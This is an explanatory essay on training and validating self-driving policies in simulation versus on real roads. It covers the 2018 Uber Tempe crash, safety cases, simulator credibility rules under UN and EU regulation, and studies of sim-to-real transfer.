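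Tesla also uses simulation alongside its fleet data. In the same talk, according to a summary by Sawyer Merritt, Elluswamy presented a neural network that generates the views from all eight of a car's cameras. Tesla uses it for testing, training and reinforcement learning. Engineers can add a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, or replay an old failure to see whether a new model handles it. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) puts both data scale and neural simulation at the core of the company's approach.

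钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘* reports that Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin in September 2026. Nobody on board can correct its steering, so it can't provide the kind of human correction that Li and colleagues used.

Wayve has moved in the same direction. In 2018, Kendall and colleagues hoped for simulations realistic enough to train a policy that could go straight into a real car, and the company later built GAIA, one of the world models mentioned earlier. The driver-assistance company comma.ai uses recorded human driving, but *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company trains its driving policy in a simulator because practising on real roads is "costly and impractical". The companies that began with road data now use it partly to build better simulators.

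### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat. Uber was testing its software and collecting data to improve it, not letting the car explore as a reinforcement learning agent does. The operator was there to catch the software's errors, and learning from takeovers also depends on a person doing this.

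The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and its inward-facing camera. The table follows the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
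| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
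| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer left |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had detected her early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept starting over with an object that seemed to be standing still or that it predicted would continue along the next lane.

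Uber built in the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software waited for the operator to deal with the emergency. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent a collision by then, the software still didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber also kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking off while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

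So safety depended on the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

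The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. They also included the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

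### Watching a car that rarely fails

The NTSB treats the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works. She had completed that test route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites studies of simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and reports that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails. It says humans are "very poor" at this task.

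The rate of harm under supervision is roughly the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the supervisor misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early policy makes a dangerous error every 10 km and an alert supervisor misses one in a thousand. An unprevented error then occurs every 10,000 km. If a later policy makes a dangerous error only every 10,000 km, but its bored supervisor misses one in five, an unprevented error occurs every 50,000 km. The supervised car is only five times safer, even though the policy makes dangerous errors a thousand times less often. If the supervisor's attention fell more steeply, the supervised car could become more dangerous even as its software improved.

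Kendall and colleagues warn that their training signal also weakens as the agent improves, because the driver intervenes less. A policy that needs one takeover every 10,000 km provides few examples to learn from, and an inattentive supervisor misses some of them.

Supervision has a better record than the Tempe crash alone suggests. Between September 2016 and that crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. In one of the other two, the test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane. In the other, it hit a parked car after the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. This is some evidence that operators usually coped, although a car can contribute to a rear-end crash by braking oddly.

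Uber had also weakened the safeguard about five months before the crash by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the video. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy and dismissed nine of them.

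When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and drove no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The NTSB said the second operator and the camera system began to address the failures of oversight. Such measures should make supervised testing much safer, but they also make it slow and expensive, which weakens the case for using real roads to gather vast experience.

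### Which kind of road learning is simulation safer than?

Simulation is clearly safer than trial and error in real traffic, even when a person supervises. Li and colleagues' vehicle learned within three hours because a person kept showing it what to do, and an agent that had to discover driving by itself would need far longer. An agent that needed one takeover a minute would need about 525,000 in a year of nonstop driving, and a supervisor who caught 99.9% of the errors would still miss more than 500.

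Simulation has almost no safety advantage over learning from recorded drives. If people record their own commutes, learning from those recordings adds no risk, because the trips would have happened anyway. Sending out drivers to collect data does add risk. At the US average rate of police-reported crashes, an extra million kilometres of driving would result in about 1.2 crashes, or fewer with safer drivers. A simulator built from recorded drives needs much of the same data, so it doesn't avoid this risk.

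A policy trained only on recordings may drive worse than one that also practises. In Li and colleagues' simulator experiment, a policy that copied 50,000 steps of human driving never reached its destination in the tests. That dataset is small, so the result is weak evidence of what Tesla can do with 500 years of driving data a day. But compounding errors are still a reason to let a policy practise, either in a simulator or on the road under supervision.

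For a supervised fleet, the comparison depends on how many road miles simulation replaces. Policies that learn in simulators also go through road tests with safety drivers, whose attention can fade in the same way. If a developer trains in simulation and then drives just as many supervised miles, with errors just as frequent, it has not reduced the risk of another crash like the one in Tempe.

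## The view that the released car must be proved safe, however it was trained

A driving policy may train for days or months and then drive thousands of cars for years. Safety engineers and regulators therefore care mainly about how the released car drives. They may welcome a training process that hurt nobody, but they don't treat it as evidence that the car is safe. They expect the same proof of safety from a developer who trained on real roads.

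Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued for a similar view. In 2018, he and Michael Wagner proposed that developers write down the simplifications behind each stage of testing and check them at a more realistic stage. If a simulator assumes clean, dry asphalt, for example, developers have to test a real car on wet leaves. They can then use simulated results as evidence, but only for uses they have checked the simulator for.

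Checking the simulator's accuracy matters more for testing than for training. If the simulated brakes are better than the real ones during training, the policy learns to brake too late, but a track test may well reveal the problem. If the policy is tested in the same simulator, the late braking looks fine, and the problem may first appear on the road, where it endangers other people.

### What a safety case contains

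Developers present their evidence in a safety case, a "structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The safety case consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

Take the claim that a car brakes for a crossing child. Nobody could test it in that form, because it leaves out the car's speed and the distance to the child. A testable version might be that in daylight, on a dry street, at up to 50 km/h, the car stops short of a child who steps out from behind a parked van at least 20 metres ahead. The argument could divide this into four smaller claims:

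1. The cameras and the software that interprets their images detect the child in time.
2. The policy then chooses to brake hard.
3. The brakes stop the car in the distance that remains.
4. The tested situations resemble the ways in which children really step into the road.

Each of these needs its own evidence. A million simulated runs that support the second claim do nothing for the first.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020. It largely lists what a safety case has to address, and it sets no pass mark. The developer has to argue that the evidence is good enough, and an independent assessor looks for flaws in the argument.

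ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, helps mainly with the fourth claim. Developers who follow it look for dangerous scenarios by asking what could stop the car from perceiving its surroundings, what other road users might do, and what could disturb the car's motion. In the child example, the answers might include low sun, a sudden sprint and a patch of ice. Under the standard, the car should avoid any foreseeable collision that a competent and careful human driver would avoid.

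### How to check a simulator

A credibility assessment is a documented check that a simulator is accurate enough for the safety claim that relies on it. Annex III of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out a detailed procedure, which closely follows UN guidance from the same period. The regulation covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a fixed area, run between fixed hubs or park themselves. The steps below come from the 2022 text of Annex III, which the Commission amended in March 2026.

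The manufacturer first describes the objective of the simulator tests, how the results will support the case for the car's safety, and the assumptions and known limits of the models. It must also show that the people who check and use the simulator are suitably trained. The assessment ends by defining an "envelope", the range of uses for which the simulator is acceptable. How much scrutiny a tool needs depends on how badly a wrong result could hurt people and how much that result influences the car. A model of the brakes would probably need a full assessment, while a program that only draws charts might need none.

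The manufacturer then checks that the program computes what its designers intended. It looks for coding mistakes, estimates numerical errors, and searches for combinations of inputs that make the simulation behave unrealistically. The length of a time step can also matter. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulator with ten steps a second can misplace the start of braking by that much.

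A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the result most. In the child example, the distance the car needs to stop is

d = vτ + v² / 2a,

where v is its speed, τ the delay between the child's appearance and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. Suppose the simulator uses a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², both invented but plausible. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car covers 4.2 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, about 18 metres in all. Another tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres, and braking at 6.5 m/s² instead of 7 adds 1.1, so the manufacturer needs to measure both numbers carefully.

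The manufacturer then runs matching scenarios in the simulator and in reality, and compares measures such as how often the car detects an object, how its speed changes, and when it begins to brake. Comparing only the final positions could hide two errors that cancel out, for example if the simulated car brakes too early but too gently. The manufacturer has to justify how large a difference is acceptable, but the procedure doesn't set a number. The approval authority examines the documents and may choose to run its own physical tests.

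The manufacturer also has to estimate how uncertain the inputs and models are, and how uncertain this makes the results. If the delay could be as long as 0.4 seconds and the deceleration as low as 6.5 m/s², the car might need 20.4 metres to stop, 2.5 more than the simulator predicts. A simulated run should therefore support the claim only if the car stops at least 2.5 metres short of the child. If the child is 20 metres away, the simulated car stops only about 2 metres short, so the run doesn't support the claim.

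Some uncertainty will remain however much the manufacturer learns, because children run at different speeds. More measurements can reduce the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, such as not knowing how quickly the camera software detects a child in a dark coat. The Commission asks manufacturers to distinguish between the two.

Finally, the manufacturer must store every version of the simulator that produced data for certification and link each result to the version and settings behind it. If the simulation involves chance, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly. All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the authority can audit. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the European Parliament and Council's older law on vehicle approval in general, requires manufacturers to report any change to a model or its software that is likely to invalidate the earlier check. The authority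 can then demand a new check.

### Which simulated runs count for the child

Whether a set of simulated runs supports the claim about the child depends on the physical tests behind it. The table gives invented examples.

| Simulated runs | Physical tests behind them | What the runs support |
|---|---|---|
| Object-level runs, in which the policy receives the child's position as numbers | Reaction and braking tests with a real car at several speeds on dry asphalt | The policy brakes in time once the software has detected the child |
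| Runs with camera images, in daylight | A child-sized dummy on a track in daylight; the software detects the real and simulated dummies at nearly the same distances | The software detects the child in daylight, within the tested range of distances and backgrounds |
| The same runs at dusk | Daylight tests only | Nothing about dusk |
| Runs on a wet road | Braking tests on dry asphalt only | Nothing about stopping on a wet road |
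| Runs in a simulator that the developer adjusted until it matched the track tests | The same track tests again | Very little until the simulator also predicts new tests |

Without the dusk tests, a serious failure could go unnoticed. Suppose the software detects a simulated child at dusk after 0.3 seconds, as before, but takes 0.6 seconds to detect a real one. In the simulator, the car stops 2 metres short. On the road, it travels 8.3 metres before it starts to brake and hits the child at about 20 km/h. More runs in the same simulator would not reveal the slower detection.

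The EU's track tests cover part of the example. They include a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h, sometimes with an object such as a ball nearby, and another that emerges from behind an obstacle in a car park. But a running child can easily reach 10 km/h. If a child appears 2 metres to the side of the car's path, the policy has 1.4 seconds before the child reaches it at walking speed, but only 0.7 seconds if the child is running. Simulation can extend the track results to faster children, but the manufacturer would need at least a few track runs at the higher speed to show that the simulator still works there. The Commission requires enough comparison scenarios to show that the simulator will perform the same way outside them, which is much harder to prove than agreement within them.

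The safety case also needs tests in which the car shouldn't brake hard, since a car that makes an emergency stop for everything would pass every test in which it must brake for a child. The EU therefore tests whether the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

Braking for pedestrians remains difficult even for ordinary cars. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed delaying a requirement for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. The rule covers potential collisions with pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving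 cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reports that a driverless Waymo car struck a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

### What regulators accept from simulation

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will have to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-road trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Their test environments, including virtual ones, have to meet credibility criteria. Simulation is therefore accepted as evidence, but it can't replace track tests or road trials.

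The binding version is UN Regulation No. 185. It relies less on pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release, as Japan's representative explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The engineer Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral", which fits the view that a car must meet the same standard however its developer trained it.

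UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but an official of the working party that drafted them told AFP to expect January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026). The guidance on interpreting them is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs expects a vote on it in March. The UN is also considering virtual tests for other vehicle rules. At a May 2026 workshop, participants had yet to agree on how to treat uncertainty, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

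Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including EU countries, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong to a 1998 agreement, under which the same requirements are a template that each country can choose to adopt.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026, as Inside Global Tech notes, so no federal rule specified how good a simulator had to be. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public how the UN draft might relate to future American rules. In September, the US Department of Transportation promised the first competency standards for automated vehicles in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the strategy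 creates no binding obligations.

NHTSA plans objective, practicable and repeatable tests of "behavioral competencies", according to a rulemaking plan published by the Office of Management and Budget. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Simulated tests can be highly repeatable, but it is unclear from the plan whether they would count. Fixed tests are easier to enforce than a safety case, which an assessor has to judge as a whole. But they are also easier to train for, because a developer can train the policy on the published scenarios until it passes them, even if it learns little about similar situations.

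For trucks, Congress may move closer to the UN approach. A House surface transport bill includes a manufacturer-led safety case, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark and leaves the technical requirements to later regulations. The UK also kept Regulation 2018/858 after leaving the EU, including its conditions for virtual tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's national rule builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. The UN draft requires virtual, track and road tests, so the Chinese rule presumably does too.

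### Why developers can't do without simulation

Developers reply that they can't collect enough road evidence for every software update. Showing statistically that a car has a low death rate would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and the next update would arrive long before the test fleet finished.

Track tests of the child scenario alone would take most of a year. Ten car speeds, five running speeds, five hiding places, four kinds of light and three road surfaces make 3,000 combinations. Ten runs of each, at five minutes a run, would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 eight-hour days, for one version of the software. Even then, a car that failed one time in ten in a given combination would have a 35% chance of passing all ten of its runs.

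This is a good argument for using simulation, but it doesn't justify using a simulator that nobody has checked. The EU lets manufacturers carry over results from earlier credibility assessments instead of starting again with every update. That makes sense if the update changes only how the policy plans its route. But if it replaces the network that interprets camera images, the developer should repeat the comparison, because the earlier one showed only that the old network reacted the same way to real and simulated children. A few dozen well-chosen track runs could reveal a large discrepancy, and that is a manageable amount of work for an update.

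A harder problem is deciding which situations to simulate. In a 2010 paper on complex networks, David Alderson and John Doyle observed that modern simulation and prototyping tools make it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are idealised enough. The safety researcher David Woods later named this "Doyle's catch". A developer can idealise the conditions too much without being dishonest. They might reasonably start with one child, a dry road and good light, and the car may stop perfectly every time, but a real street may have two children, a cyclist alongside and a van close behind.

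Comparing the simulator with reality doesn't solve this, because a simulator can reproduce the easy situations accurately. Track tests have the same weakness if they use a single dummy moving at a steady speed. Regulators can audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios and add their own. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an explanation of the UN draft that the European Commission proposed, under which authorities may run their confirmatory tests virtually, within the simulator's scope and capability. If they use the manufacturer's simulator, they can find situations that the manufacturer forgot to try, but not dangers that the simulator can't represent. So at least some of the authorities' own tests have to use a real car.

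## Whether skills learned in simulation carry over to a real car

Simulated failures are useful only if what the agent learns from them carries over to a real car, whose cameras show different images and which responds differently to steering and braking. These differences may be tiny at any one moment, but their effects can add up over a drive. A separate problem is that real road users may behave differently from simulated ones.

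### How a small mismatch adds up

Suppose a simulated car and a real car start in exactly the same state and follow the same policy. At each step, the simulator produces the same next state as the real world, except with probability at most ε. The chance that the two drives have diverged within T steps is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is never more than Tε. Until they diverge, either both cars have failed or neither has. The probabilities of a failure during the drive therefore differ by at most

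|P(simulated failure) − P(real failure)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

A ten-minute drive at ten steps a second has T = 6,000 steps. If ε = 0.0001, Tε is 0.6, and the more exact expression gives 0.45. The bound therefore allows a policy that fails in 1% of simulated drives to fail in up to 46% of real ones. The earlier bound for imitation learning grew with the square of T because it added up a loss at every step, whereas this one counts only whether a drive contains a failure.

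The bound is useful for crashes only if the simulator is extremely accurate. At the US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, a ten-minute drive at 50 km/h has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a crash. To make Tε that small, ε would have to be below two in a billion. Demonstrating this would take well over a billion real-world steps, all matching the simulator.

The bound describes the worst case, and most mismatches are harmless. If the real car drifts two centimetres further than the simulated one and the policy steers it back, the drives have diverged but the car hasn't crashed. No simulated camera image matches a real one pixel for pixel, so ε, taken literally, is 1 for a policy that uses images. The bound only makes sense for differences that change what the policy does or what happens to the car. Those differences depend on the policy as well as the simulator, so researchers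 have to identify them by experiment.

### Two simulators at comma.ai

Goff and colleagues trained driving policies in two simulators, both built from recordings of human driving, and then released them to comma.ai's customers.

The first simulator shifts recorded camera images, using an estimate of how far away each point is. If the policy steers half a metre to the left of the recorded path, the program calculates where each point would appear from there and fills in the gaps. The scene doesn't react, so a driver in the next lane carries on as before even if the car swerves towards them. The program also can't calculate how the lighting would look from the new angle, which spoils night scenes in particular. The images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, so it usually has to stay within about 4 metres.

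The second simulator is a world model with 500 million parameters, trained on 400,000 one-minute clips, or about 6,700 hours of driving. It generates five frames a second. Its input includes the previous two seconds and one second of the recording from a few seconds later, which shows where the human driver ended up. This lets the model generate a plausible way back to that point after the policy has drifted.

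The same later clip provides the training signal. At each step, a network plans a path from the car's current position to where the human driver ended up, and training pushes the policy's action towards that plan. This resembles DAgger, which also uses no reward, except that the expert is a network with access to the later clip instead of a person.

When Goff and colleagues moved the simulated car half a metre sideways, the images generated by the world model showed a smaller shift, on average over 1,500 runs. A policy trained in this simulator therefore learns from images that understate how far the car has drifted.

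For testing, the researchers used a third simulator, MetaDrive. They compared the two policies with one that had only copied recorded driving.

| How the policy trained | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Closed loop, shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Closed loop, world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

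The copied policy had the lowest error on recorded drives but was by far the worst in closed loop. The other two policies handled MetaDrive's artificial images even though they had trained on images derived from real ones. This is some evidence that they had learned to stay in a lane, not just to handle their own simulator, but the tests covered only recovering from small offsets and changing lanes.

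About 500 customers then used the two closed-loop policies for roughly two months. They made 47,047 trips with the policy trained on shifted images and 40,026 with the one trained with the world model. The system was on for 28% of the driving time and 48% of the distance with the first policy, and for 30% of the time and 52% of the distance with the second.

The policies only steered. A conventional cruise control system with radar handled the speed, and the driver had to supervise throughout. The share of time with the system on doesn't measure safety, since a driver may leave it on after a bad swerve or switch it off to park. The shares of time and distance imply that the cars travelled about two and a half times as fast with the system on, so customers probably used it mostly on fast roads, which have fewer junctions and sharp turns. Goff and colleagues give no count of crashes or takeovers.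 They also didn't release the copied policy, so the field results can't show whether closed-loop training made the cars drive better.

### Steering by the flaws in the image

A policy can succeed in a simulator by using clues that don't exist on the road. In comma.ai's first simulator, the flaws in the image grew as the car moved away from the recorded path. For example, the edge of a parked van might smear on one side whenever the car drifts left. The correct response in training is to steer right, so the policy can learn to steer right whenever the smear appears, regardless of the car's position in the lane. Drifting causes no smear on a real road, so this policy wouldn't correct the drift.

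Goff and colleagues saw their policy use such clues to predict its own next action, which they call cheating. In response, they limited how much information the policy could take from the images. The policy has two parts. The first condenses each image into a list of numbers and learns to predict things like lane lines, road edges and the car ahead. The second uses the last two seconds of these numbers to choose an action. During training, the researchers add random noise to the numbers so that together they can carry only about 700 bits. A number whose signal has three times the power of the noise carries

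½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit,

so 700 such numbers would use up the limit. For comparison, an uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels, the size used in their world model, takes up nearly 800,000 bits.

The limit leaves the first part of the network so little room that it has to discard most details that don't help it find lanes and cars. The smears may be among those details, but the limit can't guarantee this, because a single bit is enough to record which side a smear is on. The published comparison doesn't include a policy trained without the limit, so it is unclear how much the limit helped.

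Mixing real images into the training data also makes such clues less reliable. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined about 100,000 real scenes with up to 237,000 simulated ones in which the car had been moved off its recorded path. Scores rose by up to 8.6 points on a benchmark of difficult scenes and by up to 2.9 on a broader one. The difficult benchmark contains 244 real scenes and 4,164 rendered with the same technique as the simulated training scenes. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from the policies getting used to that kind of image. The broader benchmark uses only real scenes, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the training helps with real images.

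### From the simulator into a real car

By 2019, reinforcement learning in a simulator had produced policies that could steer a full-size car. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA and worked with Volkswagen to test ten models on the road. They made more than 400 test drives at 15 to 30 km/h on nine routes totaling about 2.5 km. The real streets had moving cars and pedestrians, which the simulation did not include. The safety driver had instructions to take over in any potentially risky situation.

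Some of the simulator's faults carried over too. In CARLA's first two towns, all the road markings were double lines, and policies trained only there didn't respond to single lines in real footage. On another route, the researchers placed the simulated checkpoints too far apart, which rewarded the agent for cutting across a kerb. They noticed the mistake only when the real car did much the same at that bend.

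In 2020, a team at MIT reported a similar transfer using VISTA, which shifts recorded images much as comma.ai's first simulator does. The policy steered a full-size car on roads it hadn't trained on.

These policies had to cope with real images and real physics at once. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, looked only at the physics. Their agent learned to follow a path in a very simple simulator with no tyre slip. In the real car, the agent drives a virtual car with the same simple physics, and a separate controller makes the real one follow about a tenth of a second behind. The virtual car waits if the real car falls too far back and skips forward if the real car gets ahead.

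Steinecker and colleagues tested this on a 1.9 km route in the closed test area of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, at up to 40 km/h. They don't mention a safety driver. The real car stayed within 18.5 cm of the virtual car's path, with an average sideways error of 2.9 cm. The agent doesn't need information about how the real tyres behave, as long as the controller can follow its plan. They expect the approach to fail when the real and virtual cars behave very differently, as in a skid. An emergency on a wet road may be such a case. The agent also received its route as coordinates, so the test did not assess camera-based driving.

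In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the CARLA simulator and put it into a full-size Ford E-Transit van without any training on real driving. Software labels each part of the camera image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and projects the labels onto an overhead map of the surrounding 20 by 20 metres. The policy gets the same kind of map in the simulator and on the road. It chooses a speed and how sharply to turn, and a controller calibrated for the van converts these into steering and pedal commands.

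In December 2025, the van drove on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, with a trained safety driver and a speed limit of 15 km/h. It followed another vehicle successfully in 18 of 20 trials, avoided a stationary obstacle in 16 of 20, and handled a stop sign in 15 of 20. The safety driver had to intervene four times at the stop sign, compared with 16 times for another policy that was trained with a different reward but installed in the same way.

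With so few trials, even 18 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate just below 70%. The same policy completed 8 of 30 simulated drives when it used the camera-based maps, with 9 collisions and 13 red-light violations. The road results look better because the tasks were much easier. The van did one task at a time at low speed, while the simulated routes had heavy traffic and traffic lights.

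Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the policy can lose between the simulator and the road. One part of it is

2R × δ / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward or penalty per step, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and δ measures how much the maps on the road differ from those in the last phase of training. They used γ = 0.98, which makes 1/(1 − γ)² equal to 2,500. Once δ exceeds 2%, the possible loss is greater than the whole range of total rewards, so the guarantee says nothing. Like Tε, it is correct but useful only if the simulator is very close to reality.

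*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) deals with the difference between simulated and real images, though the work involved no real car. Its simulator, Gigapixel, runs at 50,000 steps a second and draws vehicles as plain boxes and lane lines as flat strips. A teacher policy first learns by self-play, receiving the positions of other vehicles as numbers. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher from the simple images. Finally, the team retrains only the part of the student that interprets images, using pairs of real photographs and box drawings of the same scenes.

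The researchers tested the trained policy in HUGSIM, which reconstructs real streets photorealistically. One version scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same network trained to copy human driving. When the researchers left out the step that makes the network's internal response to a photograph resemble its response to the matching drawing, the score fell to 18.5. So the policy's driving skill was of little use until it could recognise the same situation in realistic images. The boxes and strips in the drawings can't show debris, bad weather or difficult light, so the policy never practises with them in self-play.

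### Do simulated scores predict performance on the road?

Policies might learn useful skills in a simulator even if their scores there are poor predictors of how well they will drive a real car. Osiński and colleagues found that, among policies that drove reasonably well, the simulated score was a poor predictor of the share of the route the real car completed without help. Comparing each policy's steering with a recording of a human driver worked better, although the evidence was statistically weak. In the comma.ai results, however, the policy with the lowest error on recordings drove worst. The results may differ because Osiński and colleagues compared only policies trained in closed loop. Error on recordings may help rank policies that can already recover from their own mistakes, without showing whether a policy can do so.

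*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and real results for four planners, the part of the software that decides how the car should move, though here they mainly controlled its speed. The team's new planner, also called TreeIRL, searches through possible sequences of braking and accelerating, and a network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the one that looks most human. The experiment tests whether a simulator can be used to distinguish good planners from bad ones. It doesn't test whether skills learned in a simulator transfer, because the network learned from human driving.

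The team ran each planner through 717 detailed simulations and then drove Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver and a test engineer on board.

| Planner | Front collisions per simulation | Road miles | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned choice from a fixed list of options | 0.05 | 64 | 1.4 |
| The same with a safety filter | 0.03 | 88 | 6.8 |
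| Search without the learned choice | 0.04 | 116 | 7.7 |
| TreeIRL | 0.03 | 268 | 17.9 |

The weakest planner had less than twice as many front collisions as TreeIRL in simulation, but it needed takeovers more than 12 times as often as TreeIRL on the road. The planner with the safety filter matched TreeIRL's collision rate in simulation but needed takeovers more than 2.5 times as often on the road.

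Part of the difference arises because the safety driver takes over when a situation looks dangerous, whether or not a collision would have followed. When the team replayed the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number did not end in a collision. The numbers are also small, at about 45 takeovers for the weakest planner and 15 for TreeIRL. Still, anyone relying on the simulated collision rates would have badly underestimated how differently these cars drove.

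Tomov and colleagues also built their own version of Gigaflow, since no public code was available. It left the drivable area in about 11% of their simulated scenarios, compared with about 1% for TreeIRL, so they didn't try it on the road. Their version may be worse than the original.

### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards without changing its direction of travel. Researchers study such manoeuvres as a last resort for avoiding a collision when braking is no longer enough. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned controller that performs J-turns as a fixed series of commands. Its two most important settings are the reverse speed at which it starts to steer and the angle at which it begins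 to stop the spin. In earlier work, it had succeeded in about 90% of simulated attempts, all on dry asphalt and from the same starting state.

The new study tested the controller in 1,152 CARLA trials, covering every combination of four weather conditions, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, four reverse speeds, three angles, day and night, and three lengths of driving afterwards. To pass, the car had to turn to within 10 degrees of 180 and be barely spinning or sliding when the controller handed back control. Only 195 trials (16.9%) passed.

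The trial results exaggerate how badly the controller copes with new conditions, because the trials also varied the controller's own settings. Six of the 12 combinations of speed and angle never passed, while the best passed in 56.2% of trials. Every trial that began half a second after CARLA placed the car in the scene also failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension after being dropped onto the road, which doesn't happen to a real car. Without those trials, the best combination passed 75% of the time.

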